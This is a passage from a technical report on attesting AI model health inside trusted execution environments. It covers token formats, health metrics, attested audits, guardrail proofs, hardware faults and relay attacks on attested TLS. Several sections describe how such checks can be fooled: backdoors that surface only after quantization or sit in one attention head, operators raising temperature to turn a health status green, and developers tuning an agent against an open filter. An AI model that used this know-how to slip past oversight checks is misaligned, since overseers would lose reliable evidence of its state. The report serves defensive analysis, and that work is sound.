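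| Model state | Hashes of the weights and configuration, the architecture's name, health metrics, their permitted limits, and a green, yellow or red status |
| Provenance | Proof that somebody registered the model in an append-only public log, a hash of its list of components, and a hash of the training data |
| Execution context | An inference number, the time, the duration, the nonce, the MAI-1 version and the conformance level |

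Unlike AIR, MAI-1 puts the quote itself in the token and has a place for GPU evidence. It requires four health metrics, such as drift from a baseline, and has an optional fifth for chip temperature. The token also contains the limits for these metrics, so a reader can confirm that a green status follows from the numbers. Fields argues that this prevents operators from grading themselves, but the same workload reports both the measurements and the limits. His text describes a field that would name whoever certified the limits, but the published layout of the model state block omits it.

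The token does not contain the model's answer, so Fields adds a decision receipt, a smaller signed record that accompanies each output. The receipt contains a hash of the output, the inference number, the time, the nonce, the compliance status, the root of a Merkle tree over the full token, and an address for finding the token. The same key must sign the token and the receipt, and a mismatch between them counts as a red status. Someone who has an answer and its receipt can look up the state of the model that supposedly produced it.

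The decision receipt has no hash of the request, so it cannot show which request the output answered. AIR includes hashes of both the request and the output. MAI-1 also requires the inference number in the receipt to match the one in the token. Each inference has its own number, so this seems to require a new token for every answer, even at the commercial conformance level, where the workload may measure the health metrics only once an hour.

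A bigger obstacle is that Fields has not published the whole design. He reserves the composition protocol for a private version of the specification. The protocol includes how to build the Merkle tree, how to nest the parts of the token and bind them together, and how to show an auditor only some of them. An outside developer could create the listed fields but could not compute the root that a decision receipt needs, or check another company's root. Two companies working from the public text could also produce incompatible tokens.

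Fields requires a "security-level" claim in the public part and attributes it to the EAT standard. But according to Tsyrulnikov, the working group removed that claim before publishing the standard because a device's statement about its own security proves nothing.

### A sample health token

Suppose Northgate Compute, an invented operator, runs an invented model called Larkspur-70B on a server with two Intel processors and eight Blackwell GPUs. A customer sends a nonce and asks for a health token. The sample below combines ideas from AIR and MAI-1 but conforms to neither. It shows only the first and last digits of the hashes and random numbers.

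| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| profile | sample-health-v1 | The rules for reading the token |
| issuer | Northgate Compute | The operator's name |
| token_id | 5e1c…90ab | A random number unique to this token |
| nonce | 71d4…0be6 | The random number that the customer sent |
| issued_at | 1 December 2026, 12:00:05 UTC | The workload's clock at signing |
| model_name | Larkspur-70B, version 2.1 | The operator's label for the model |
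| model_hash | 9f3a…c21e | Hash of a manifest covering the weights, tokenizer and configuration files |
| runtime_hash | b07d…46f8 | Hash of the inference program's settings, including numerical precision |
| machine_name | server-0417 | The operator's label for the server |
| quote_hash | 44c8…e19d | Hash of the TDX quote |
| measurements | MRTD, RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Register values copied from the quote |
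| gpu_evidence_hash | d2f0…7a35 | Hash of the eight GPU reports |
| health_metric | drift = 0.012 | How far the model's outputs have moved from an approved baseline |
| health_limit | 0.050 | The largest permitted drift |
| health_test_hash | 18be…d503 | Hash of the 500 test prompts and baseline outputs |
| health_measured_at | 1 December 2026, 11:40:00 UTC | The workload's clock at the end of the test |
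| signature | 64 bytes | Ed25519 signature over all the other fields |

The customer also needs the quote, the GPU reports and the manifest, because the token contains only their hashes. Without quote_hash and a signing key that the quote covers, the token could come from any computer. The name "server-0417" does not prove which machine issued the token, since Northgate could give that name to any machine.

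The health metric needs its own supporting fields. A customer cannot interpret a drift of 0.012 without knowing the test, and an operator could lower the number by quietly choosing easier prompts. Anyone who has the approved test set can detect such a change by checking the hash. The token also needs a separate measurement time because the workload signed it 20 minutes after the test, and a customer who saw only issued_at might assume that the drift figure was new.

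The sample token has no request or response hash because it describes the model's condition rather than a particular answer. To link an answer to the token, the workload could sign a small receipt containing the hashes of the request, the answer and the token. This would be similar to MAI-1's decision receipt, but with the request hash that MAI-1's receipt lacks.

### What a model hash leaves out

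Tsyrulnikov cautions that a model hash identifies the stored files, not the computation the server performs. For example, an inference program can hash the original file and then quantize the weights while loading the model. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and time but loses some precision. If the program rounds weights to the nearest 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. The hash still matches the approved model, although the GPU is using different numbers.

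If the developer quantizes the model before distributing it, the new file's hash won't match the approved file's, even if the model behaves almost the same. Somebody has to state that the new file came from the approved one.

Sharif proposes a signed record of quantization that contains hashes of the model before and after, the quantization method, a hash of the tool, and each layer's largest error and mean squared error. A Verifier can reject a model whose errors are unusually high. This would catch crude tampering, but Sharif also cites research in which attackers hid harmful behaviour that appeared only after quantization, with a reported success rate of 88.7%. Error limits may not stop such an attack, because an attacker who controls the original weights could choose them so that ordinary rounding produces the harmful version.

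Changes to the GPU's programs (kernels) can also affect the result. A common optimisation, kernel fusion, combines several steps into one program and may change the order of additions. The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. A language model performs billions of such operations, and a small difference can occasionally change which word it selects. Tsyrulnikov also lists speculative decoding, in which a cheaper method, often a smaller model, drafts several words for the main model to check. When a smaller model is used, a hash of the main model's files does not cover it.

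Other settings can change the output much more. The model's files usually don't include the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, or sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model, may come in its own file. Duddu and He include the adapter in their model measurement and cover the system prompt in a separate attestation for each inference.

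The sample token's runtime_hash, together with the registers that identify the inference program, lets a Verifier find out how the server should load and run the files. The Verifier still cannot use them to repeat the computation exactly. Tsyrulnikov notes that inference on production GPUs does not give bit-for-bit identical results across runs. Sokolov adds that a repeat would need the sampling settings, the internal state of the random number generator, and the same numerical software throughout.

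### Testing the link between a record and a quote

In an experiment with the TPM emulator swtpm, Sokolov detected a changed model measurement and an old quote. He also tested whether a verifier could detect a false record. He simulated a boot that extended four of the emulator's registers, the fourth of which held a made-up digest standing in for the model's hash.

He then created a synthetic record of an AI agent's action and its outcome. The program hashed the outcome and combined the hash with a fresh nonce, and the emulated TPM included the result in its signed quote. A TPM quote has a field for such outside data, similar to TDX's REPORTDATA. A simple checker verified the signature and the outside data, and compared the registers with values recorded earlier from the good state.

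| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | Nothing; the nonce was fresh | Attested |
| Swapped model measurement | A different digest in the fourth register | Contested: the signature was valid, but the registers did not match |
| Replayed quote | The first quote, sent in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | A false outcome, presented with the first quote | Rejected |

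The forged outcome failed because its hash did not match the one inside the quote. An operator therefore couldn't attach a more favorable record to a good quote.

Sokolov states several limits besides the lack of real hardware. His checking program did not examine a manufacturer's certificates or produce standard attestation results. The agent's record was artificial. He tested only one way that evidence can expire, and his mapping from these verdicts to the draft standards' vocabulary is provisional.

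The cases involved no model, which is the most important limit for a health token. The second case shows that the check detects a different digest in the register, but not that a real inference program would put the correct digest there after loading a different model. Duddu and He's system covers part of that step by hashing real weights on a TDX server with a GPU, but they report only its overhead, not a test in which somebody swaps the model.

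## What can "model health" mean, and can the machine measure it?

The sample token lists a drift of 0.012 against a limit of 0.050. Its signature and quote can show which program computed that number, but the number is only useful if it changes when the model starts to fail. The two main ways for a workload to get such a number are to calculate statistics from the model's internals and ordinary traffic, as Fields proposes, or to give the model fixed test prompts and check the answers. Two research groups have built systems that run attested tests and have measured the overhead. There is little evidence that Fields's statistics would reveal a failing model in service, and one of those statistics can't change after training.

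### The proposed metrics

*The Model State Attestation Framework* (MSAF; Fields, 2026) lists five properties that a healthy model should keep within limits. MAI-1 builds on MSAF but changes most of the definitions.

| Metric | MSAF | MAI-1 | MAI-1 status after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy floor | Entropy of the model's outputs, H ≥ H_min | The same, over a sliding window of requests | Red |
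| Gradient stability | Gradient size ÷ its running average ≤ κ_max, about 10 | Largest Lyapunov exponent of the parameters, λ_max ≤ λ_crit | Yellow or red |
| Drift | Divergence of current inputs from a baseline ≤ D_max | Divergence of current outputs from a baseline ≤ D_max | Yellow, then red if it lasts |
| Structural coherence | Eigenvalues of a graph between 0.8 and 1.2 | Dirichlet energy between a minimum and a maximum | Yellow or red |
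| Chip temperature | None | T_SRAM ≤ T_ceil | Red |

MSAF's fifth property is a stability condition for neural networks that control something, such as a robot, in a feedback loop. It has no obvious meaning for a model that answers questions.

In MAI-1, a green status means every metric is within its limits. Yellow is a warning that calls for closer monitoring. Red triggers an automatic response, such as suspending the model, returning to a verified copy or alerting a person. A temperature breach also invalidates all other measurements taken at the same time.

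Fields specifies what to report but deliberately leaves the calculation method open, so two operators could follow MAI-1 and report different numbers for the same model. He keeps the procedure for choosing the entropy floor in the private version of the specification. The published fields are also numbers without units, although an entropy of 1.00 bits is 0.69 in nats, the other common unit.

### Gradients without training

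During training, a program repeatedly measures the model's error and computes a gradient, which shows how the error would change with each weight. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. MSAF compares the size of each gradient with its recent average and treats a tenfold jump as an anomaly.

Gradient spikes during training are a warning sign of faulty hardware. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that hardware faults that give wrong results without reporting an error can cause brief spikes in the gradient and the training error, and sometimes lasting changes to the parameters. In experiments on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating the latest training step after an alarm effectively limited the damage.

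*TrainSDC* (2026) gives detection rates for another method, which checks the forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output. The method caught 71% of injected faults in Llama 3.2-1B and 63% in Qwen3-0.6B, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. It caught 78% to 86% of faults that altered 100,000 numbers, but only 41% to 43% of those that altered ten. Inference also uses a forward pass, so similar checks might work on a server, but these experiments covered only training.

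A deployed model normally has frozen weights. The server runs the forward pass and never updates anything, so it has no training gradients to monitor. MAI-1 replaces MSAF's gradient ratio with a Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly small differences grow. If two copies of a system start a distance d₀ apart and are dₜ apart after time t, the exponent is roughly

λ = (1/t) × ln(dₜ / d₀)

MAI-1 applies this to the model's parameters. If the parameters are frozen, two slightly different copies stay the same distance apart, so dₜ / d₀ is 1 and λ is 0, whether the model gives good answers or nonsense. The metric could be useful in a system that keeps learning while it serves customers, but MAI-1 requires it for every model, even at the research level.

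### Entropy and drift: a worked example

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. For current shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and baseline shares q₁, q₂ and so on, the formulas are

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a shop uses a model to label customer messages as billing, delivery, returns or other. When the shop approved the model, the four labels had shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This week the shares are 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02. The entropies and the divergence are:

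- baseline entropy: 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.85 bits
- current entropy: 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.292 + 0.113 = 1.23 bits
- divergence from the baseline: 0.565 − 0.117 − 0.106 − 0.046 = 0.30 bits

One possible cause is a billing error that led many customers to write about their bills, in which case the model may be labelling every message correctly. Another is that the model has broken. It might be choosing labels at random, regardless of the message, and choosing "billing" 70% of the time, while customers ask about the same things as before. The model would then be right with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 36%.

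The table adds a second broken model, which also guesses, but its guesses happen to match the baseline shares. The status assumes an entropy floor of 1.5 bits and a drift limit of 0.25 bits.

| Situation | Entropy | Divergence | Correct labels per 1,000 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working model, usual messages | 1.85 | 0 | 1,000 | Green |
| Working model, more billing messages | 1.23 | 0.30 | 1,000 | Red |
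| Broken model, guesses mostly "billing" | 1.23 | 0.30 | About 358 | Red |
| Broken model, guesses in baseline shares | 1.85 | 0 | About 300 | Green |

The two metrics cannot distinguish the second case from the third, and they fail to detect the worst model. Under MAI-1, a red status could suspend a working model when customers need it most. MSAF's version of drift does worse because it compares inputs, so it would be high for the working model with more billing messages and zero for both broken ones.

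A fixed set of test prompts removes part of the ambiguity, since the mix of questions stays the same. The sample token measures drift this way. But a model that picks answers at random in the same proportions as the baseline would still pass, so the workload has to compare the answers to each prompt as well as the totals.

Models that write text raise a further difficulty because they choose each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and the right amount of entropy depends on the prompt. A question about the capital of France should leave almost no uncertainty, whereas a request for a story should leave plenty. Average entropy over recent traffic therefore depends heavily on what people asked. The main research behind the entropy floor concerns models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Fields gives the example of medical text generators that stop mentioning rare but dangerous findings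 such as a collapsed lung. A frozen model can't develop this fault in service, but an operator could deploy a model that already has it.

### Representations and chip temperature

Inside a model, each input becomes a long list of numbers called a representation. Dirichlet energy measures how much these representations differ between related inputs. The workload treats the inputs as points in a graph, connects the related ones, and adds up the squared distances along the connections:

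E = Σ ‖f(i) − f(j)‖², over every connected pair i, j

If a graph connects the first of three inputs to the second and the second to the third, and their representations are 0, 1 and 3, the energy is 1² + 2² = 5. If the model has collapsed and represents all three as 0, the energy is 0. A lower limit on the energy could detect a model that no longer distinguishes between inputs. However, the energy depends on how the operator builds the graph, and doubling every representation in the first example raises it to 20 without changing the pattern.

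MSAF gives this energy formula but applies its limits of 0.8 and 1.2 to the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which depend on which points are connected, not on where the points lie. In the three-point example the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3 for both the working model and the collapsed one, so two of the three are always outside the limits. The eigenvalues could change in a collapse only if the workload rebuilt the graph from the new representations each time. MAI-1 drops the fixed limits and uses validation data to set a band for the energy, which makes more sense. Neither document includes a trial in which the band separates a failing deployed model from a working one.

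The temperature metric has a plausible purpose, since overheated memory can corrupt the weights and every other measurement. Fields derives the temperature limit from manufacturers' data and JESD79-5B, a standard for DDR5, the main memory next to a server's processor. But the metric applies to SRAM, the small, fast memory inside the GPU. Temperature is also only an indirect sign of trouble, because a cool chip can have a manufacturing defect and a hot one may still calculate correctly.

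### Running benchmarks inside the protected machine

A more direct approach is to test the model and attest the score. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, a program inside a TDX guest loads the model, its tokenizer and a test set, and runs the test on an H100 GPU. The program puts hashes of these inputs and of the score in REPORTDATA. A Verifier that recognises the program can then determine which model got which score on which test.

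As with weights, the program must hash the same data that it uses. If the test set is too large for protected memory, the program hashes each question as it arrives from the disk and multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime. For example, with a small prime of 11, hashes of 3, 5 and 7 multiply to 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. The order of multiplication doesn't change the result, so the program can read the questions in random order. Each hash also covers the question's position in the set, so the host can't swap two questions unnoticed.

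Chantasantitam and colleagues tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 fields, and on German–English translation. They also timed ordinary prompts. The percentages below are the share of total time taken by measurement and attestation.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Phi-4-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, test set in memory | 7.9 min (2.5%) | 13.3 min (0.9%) | 8.5 min (1.4%) |
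| MMLU, test set on disk | 8.8 min (11.2%) | 14.4 min (7.7%) | 9.4 min (10.3%) |
| Translation, test set in memory | 121.7 min (0.4%) | 242.2 min (0.1%) | 119.0 min (0.2%) |
| One prompt | 43 s (66.4%) | 41 s (45.5%) | 30 s (55.3%) |
| Session of 50 prompts | 256 s (11.4%) | 490 s (3.8%) | 249 s (6.7%) |

The single prompt was slow mainly because the program hashed all the weights for it, which took 27 of Llama's 43 seconds. In a long test, hashing is a tiny share of the total time, and the test itself takes up most of the rest. A server that ran this MMLU test with Llama every hour, the minimum frequency at MAI-1's commercial level, would spend about 13% of its time on it. A shorter test would reduce that share but give a noisier score.

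*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for an auditor and a model developer who do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to hide the questions so that the developer can't prepare for them. Both send encrypted files to an AWS Nitro Enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed record of the score with hashes of the model and the audit. Another enclave can later serve the model to customers. It checks that the model's hash matches the one in the record and attaches the audit score to each answer.

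The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The compressed model got 51.4% of the MMLU questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Its rate of toxic answers was almost the same, at 2.4% compared with 2.6%. A health check that counted only toxic answers would not have detected the loss of accuracy.

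Schnabl and colleagues also ran the compressed model on two other processor set-ups without an enclave, and got 52.6% and 48.6%. They attribute these differences to randomness in how the model chooses words. If the same model can vary by four points between runs, a limit tight enough to catch a three-point decline would also produce false alarms.

Because the paper's enclave had no GPU, it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61) relative to the GPU. The later TDX and H100 results suggest that a confidential GPU removes most of the enclave's penalty.

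The score attached to each answer comes from the original audit. The serving enclave confirms that it has the same weights but doesn't repeat the test, so a new fault in the serving software wouldn't change the score.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

An operator can also attest that a safety filter checked each answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source filter and a program that enforces it inside a Nitro Enclave. The enclave measures both and then loads the developer's private AI agent. Every message to or from the agent passes through the measured program, which places a hash of the request and response in a signed attestation document. A user can check this document against the published code.

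Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code in ten trials, the attestation document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification detected every change. The enclave increased response times by 34% on average. Creating an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave needs a lot of memory.

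In these experiments, the attestation did not cover the filter's model, Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. The enclave called the model through an outside service. The measured code proves which service the enclave called, but the user has to trust that service to run the right model.

The filter also caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and only 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. A valid proof could therefore accompany an unsafe answer that the filter missed. Because the filter is open source, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until the agent's harmful answers pass. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

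### Bit flips and silent errors

Memory in data-centre GPUs usually has extra check bits, which let the hardware correct small errors and count them. A health token could include these counts, and an operator might replace a chip if its count is rising. But the counters miss faults outside the protected circuits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) uses "silent data corruption" to mean wrong results that come without any indication from the hardware. A token could therefore correctly list zero errors while the GPU miscalculates.

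*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a single error can affect a medical language model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered 43 of 60 exam questions correctly. The researchers then repeated those questions while flipping one bit in an accumulator, a 32-bit running total inside the attention calculation. Flipping the lowest bit changes the total by 1, and flipping bit 30 changes it by more than a billion.

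Flips in the lower 24 bits had no effect on the answers. Flips in the top eight changed the chosen answer in 5.8% of 86 trials, but changed the generated text in 84.9%. A test that checked only the chosen answer would have caught 5 of the 73 trials with altered text.

This suggests that a health test should compare the whole output with a stored copy, not just the score. The comparison was easy for the medical model because it gave identical text after every fault-free restart. Production servers often give different text from one run to the next because rounding can vary. Fields allows for this with tolerance bands, but acknowledges that wider bands leave more room for an attacker.

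A scheduled test can also detect a fault only if the fault is present while the test runs. It could find a permanently damaged circuit that affects the tested calculations, but it would miss a single bit flip between tests. Real faults may not resemble single bit flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated faults in a production GPU design for three million simulator-hours because earlier software experiments had relied on hypothetical error patterns.

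### What would have caught known failures?

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of quality failures in its Claude models. One of them, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), covers three overlapping bugs from August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit, so an answer in English might include a Thai word. The third came from a compiler, which prepares code for a particular chip. This bug sometimes excluded the most probable next token, depending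 on how many requests the chip processed together and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic traced all three bugs to its infrastructure, so hashes of the weights would probably have matched throughout. The second and third bugs came from updates that Anthropic deployed. Those updates would have changed the hash of the serving software, but Anthropic would presumably have approved the new hashes along with the new software.

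MAI-1's metrics would probably have missed them too. An entropy floor detects too little variety, but stray foreign words add variety. An error in a small share of tokens also has little effect on an average over many requests. Anthropic's own benchmarks didn't catch the problems, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on production systems.

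Where a test runs also matters. A workload that tests itself on a correctly configured server can't detect that a router is sending customers elsewhere. If the 500 prompts in the sample token's test went through the public service instead, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would send about four to the wrong servers, too few to affect the average noticeably. A rate of 16% would send about 80. In practice these counts would vary more, because Anthropic's router tended to keep sending a user to the same server.

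A second case, from spring 2026, involved no fault on the inference servers at all. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at programming.

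Internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A broader set later showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop on one test. A token reporting that the inference server was healthy would have been accurate throughout, but it would not have helped a customer whose programming tool had become forgetful. A token that included a hash of the standing instructions would have shown that they had changed, but not that the change did harm.

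The table compares these failures with tests that a workload runs on itself.

| Failure | Would a self-test inside the server catch it? | A more promising check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | No, the routing happens earlier | Test prompts sent as ordinary requests |
| Foreign words in answers | Probably, if the test produces enough text | A search for unexpected characters |
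| Most probable token removed | Only under the same load as real traffic | Comparison with an exact calculation |
| Claude Code changes | No, the inference servers worked normally | Long test sessions in the finished product |
| One-off bit flip | Only if it happens during the test | Repeating or checking individual calculations |
| Permanent chip fault | Probably, if the test uses the damaged circuit | Comparison of the full text with a stored copy |

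Customers can also run tests from outside. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a newsletter article from October 2026, describes LiveNerf, an open-source tracker that runs the same 78 hard questions on Claude Opus 5.5 every day and uses another model as a control. Its results showed no change through October 23. The next day, a developer who had just announced his departure from the Claude Code team asked in a post whether the model had become "dumber", and the post drew more than 900,000 views. The tracker had no result yet for that period, so it could not be used to check the complaint. It also fixes the model's reasoning effort, so it would have missed the March 4 change. Its author has flagged eight answers in the key that look wrong. Still, anyone can inspect the questions and repeat the test without trusting the operator's hardware or software.

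### Healthy by every metric, and still unsafe

A model can run exactly as its developer intended and still behave badly. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) tested several open models at different levels of compression. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions. But roughly one in four of their answers to open questions contained unprompted stereotypes, in all eight languages tested. One compressed model's answer to a Russian prompt included the claim that women on average have more developed emotional intelligence.

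Another AI model judged these answers, and Ferrara cautions that the measured effect of compression depends on which judge he used. The rate stayed between about 24% and 27% across the compression levels he examined, so compression may not be the main cause. The safety checks missed the stereotypes because they relied on short exchanges. A token could accurately record a perfect score on such a test. Schnabl and colleagues' system would allow an audit of a compressed model to replace an audit of the full one, and Ferrara's results are a reason to test the version that customers use.

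Fields acknowledges that his metrics reduce risk but do not guarantee safe behaviour. He cites Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what arbitrary programs do. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a model with fixed weights and a limited prompt length, because it has finitely many possible inputs. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could test them all.

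An attacker can exploit untested inputs with a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until it sees a particular trigger. Fields cites one such attack that lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than 1%, and another that replaced a single attention head, a small part of the model, and succeeded more than 99.55% of the time. Both models would score well on a health test that didn't include the trigger. If the backdoor was already in the approved weights, the model hash would also match.

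Metrics also become less reliable when somebody has a reason to improve them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In the shop example, the model that guesses mostly "billing" has an entropy of 1.23 bits and a red status. The operator could raise the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random. At a temperature of 2, the label shares become 0.49, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.08. Entropy rises to 1.74 bits and divergence falls to 0.02, so the status turns green even though the share of correct labels falls from 36% to 32%.

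Tests with correct answers are harder to pass this way, but an operator who knows the questions can train the model on them or store the answers in advance. Schnabl and colleagues keep the questions encrypted to prevent this, but customers then can't repeat the test or judge whether its questions are good, so they have to rely on the auditor who wrote them.

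## What ties the token to one particular machine?

Northgate Compute's sample token has an Ed25519 signature over all its other fields, including the name server-0417. But the private key is only 32 bytes long, and an administrator who copied it to a laptop could sign valid tokens for a server that no longer exists. The customer therefore needs evidence that the key exists only inside the approved workload, on genuine hardware.

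### Binding the key to the hardware

Key binding supplies this evidence by placing the public key, or a hash that covers it, inside the hardware's quote:

1. The workload generates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there.
2. It puts the public key, or the hash, in the part of the quote that the workload can fill in.
3. The hardware signs the quote, which now covers both the workload's measurements and its key.
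4. The workload signs tokens with the private key.
5. The Verifier checks the quote, confirms that it covers the public key, and uses that key to check the token.

A key made on the laptop fails because no acceptable quote covers it. The administrator could run another program in a genuine TEE and have it request a quote over the laptop's key, but that program's measurements would not match the reference values. The Verifier also needs assurance that the approved program never exports its private key.

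A public key written only in the token doesn't prove which machine signed it, since a laptop can write its own key there as easily as a server can. Tsyrulnikov therefore puts AIR's binding in the attestation quote, and requires that binding for any receipt presented as proof of a TEE. He gives one construction for each of AIR's two platforms.

On AWS Nitro Enclaves, the workload places its public key in the attestation document's user_data field. The Nitro Security Module issues and signs the whole document, and a Verifier can read the key directly.

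On TDX, the workload fills the 64-byte REPORTDATA field with a SHA-512 hash of several inputs. The sizes below are for Tsyrulnikov's own label and example platform.

| Input, in order | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Label that identifies this construction | 25 |
| Platform name, such as gcp-cs-tdx | 10 |
| Protocol version | 4 |
| Public key for the connection's handshake | 32 |
| Public key for signing receipts | 32 |
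| Session nonce | 32 |
| Flag, followed by a hash of other platform evidence if there is any | 1 or 33 |

A four-byte length precedes each of the label, the platform name, the two keys and the nonce, so the full input is 156 or 188 bytes. Without the lengths, "ab" followed by "c" would produce the same hash as "a" followed by "bc". The Verifier rebuilds the input, hashes it, and rejects the quote if the result differs from REPORTDATA.

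AIR allows the workload to use the receipt key only to sign receipts. A workload that needs to sign anything else must create and attest a separate key. If the workload also used the receipt key to log in to another service by signing whatever bytes that service sent, a malicious service could send the bytes of a false receipt and get back a valid signature. A TPM restricts its attestation key for the same reason.

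The hardware does not check how the workload made its key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid quote can therefore cover a predictable key, or one that somebody else also holds. This could happen if two virtual machines start with the same random number generator state. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could also return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, although the paper does not claim that this flaw broke any attested system.

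### A genuine chip, this chip, or this place

People often read a valid quote as proof of more than it shows. For server-0417, there are three separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A genuine TDX processor signed the quote | A certificate chain that ends at Intel |
| The processor in server-0417 signed it | A chip identifier, and a trustworthy record that this chip is in server-0417 |
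| The processor is in Northgate's data centre | Separate evidence of location or custody, meaning who physically controls the hardware |

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide says the signature check guarantees that a genuine Intel CPU generated the quote. This excludes the laptop, but not a second TDX server at another location.

Quotes usually contain something specific to the chip. Intel's include a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), a number of 16 or 32 bytes. The chip-specific keys in AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs serve the same purpose. AIR receipts contain no device identifier, because Tsyrulnikov prohibits the EAT standard's identity claims. A Verifier must use the quote to identify the machine that signed a receipt.

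Permanent identifiers reduce privacy. Lundblade and colleagues warn in the EAT standard that any group of relying parties can track a device by comparing tokens. Tracking a phone amounts to tracking its owner. Tracking AI servers could reveal how many machines an operator has and which customers share them. It could also help an attacker who wants one person's messages find out which server to break into.

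Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) describes a defence against such targeting. Private Processing runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The client can see which AMD chip signed the report, but requests travel through an outside company's relay that hides the user's network address. The relay is meant to stop Meta from steering a particular user to a particular machine.

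Another option is an identifier that can change, such as Intel's PIID, which takes a new value after a factory reset of the platform's SGX state. Records tied to the old value then no longer match the machine. The reset is useful after a security failure or a sale, but it could also separate a server from a bad record.

### Relayed evidence

Key binding identifies the machine that issued a token, but a different machine may be answering the customer's questions. Suppose Northgate keeps server-0417 healthy but sends most customers to a cheaper machine with a smaller model. When a customer requests a health token, the cheaper machine forwards the nonce to server-0417 and returns the reply, in which the nonce, signature and quote are all valid. This is a relay attack, in which one machine presents another's evidence as its own.

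A receipt with hashes of the request and answer, as in AIR, would expose the smaller model, because server-0417 would not sign a receipt for an answer it had not produced. But the cheap machine could also forward the question to server-0417 and keep a copy. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes this case, in which the client gets the expected result after its confidentiality is already lost. The customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the attested workload to prevent this.

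Attested TLS is meant to tie the token to one machine. TLS is the protocol that protects web traffic. In its opening handshake, the client and server exchange public values from which each computes the same secret, and the server signs the exchange with a private key. In attested TLS, the server also presents a quote, which typically covers the matching public key. A machine in the middle can forward the quote, but it cannot sign the handshake without the private key.

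Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet studied what happens if an attacker obtains that private key. Their paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, which the ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted, concerns systems that present the quote during the handshake. The attack has four steps:

1. The client tries to reach the genuine workload but connects to the attacker, and sends a nonce.
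2. The attacker forwards the nonce to the workload and gets a fresh quote that covers it.
3. The attacker agrees on its own secret with the client, signs the handshake with the stolen key, and presents the quote.
4. The client finds everything valid and encrypts its data for the attacker.

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. According to Sardar and colleagues, they tested seven ways to bind the quote to the connection:

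- the client's ordinary TLS nonce
- a separate nonce for attestation
- the early exporter, a value that TLS can compute before the two sides share a secret
- the server's public key
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter
- the attestation nonce with the public key
- the attestation nonce with both

None of them stopped the relay. These values don't depend on the secret that the client and server compute together, so they can all be the same in the attacker's connection as in the genuine one.

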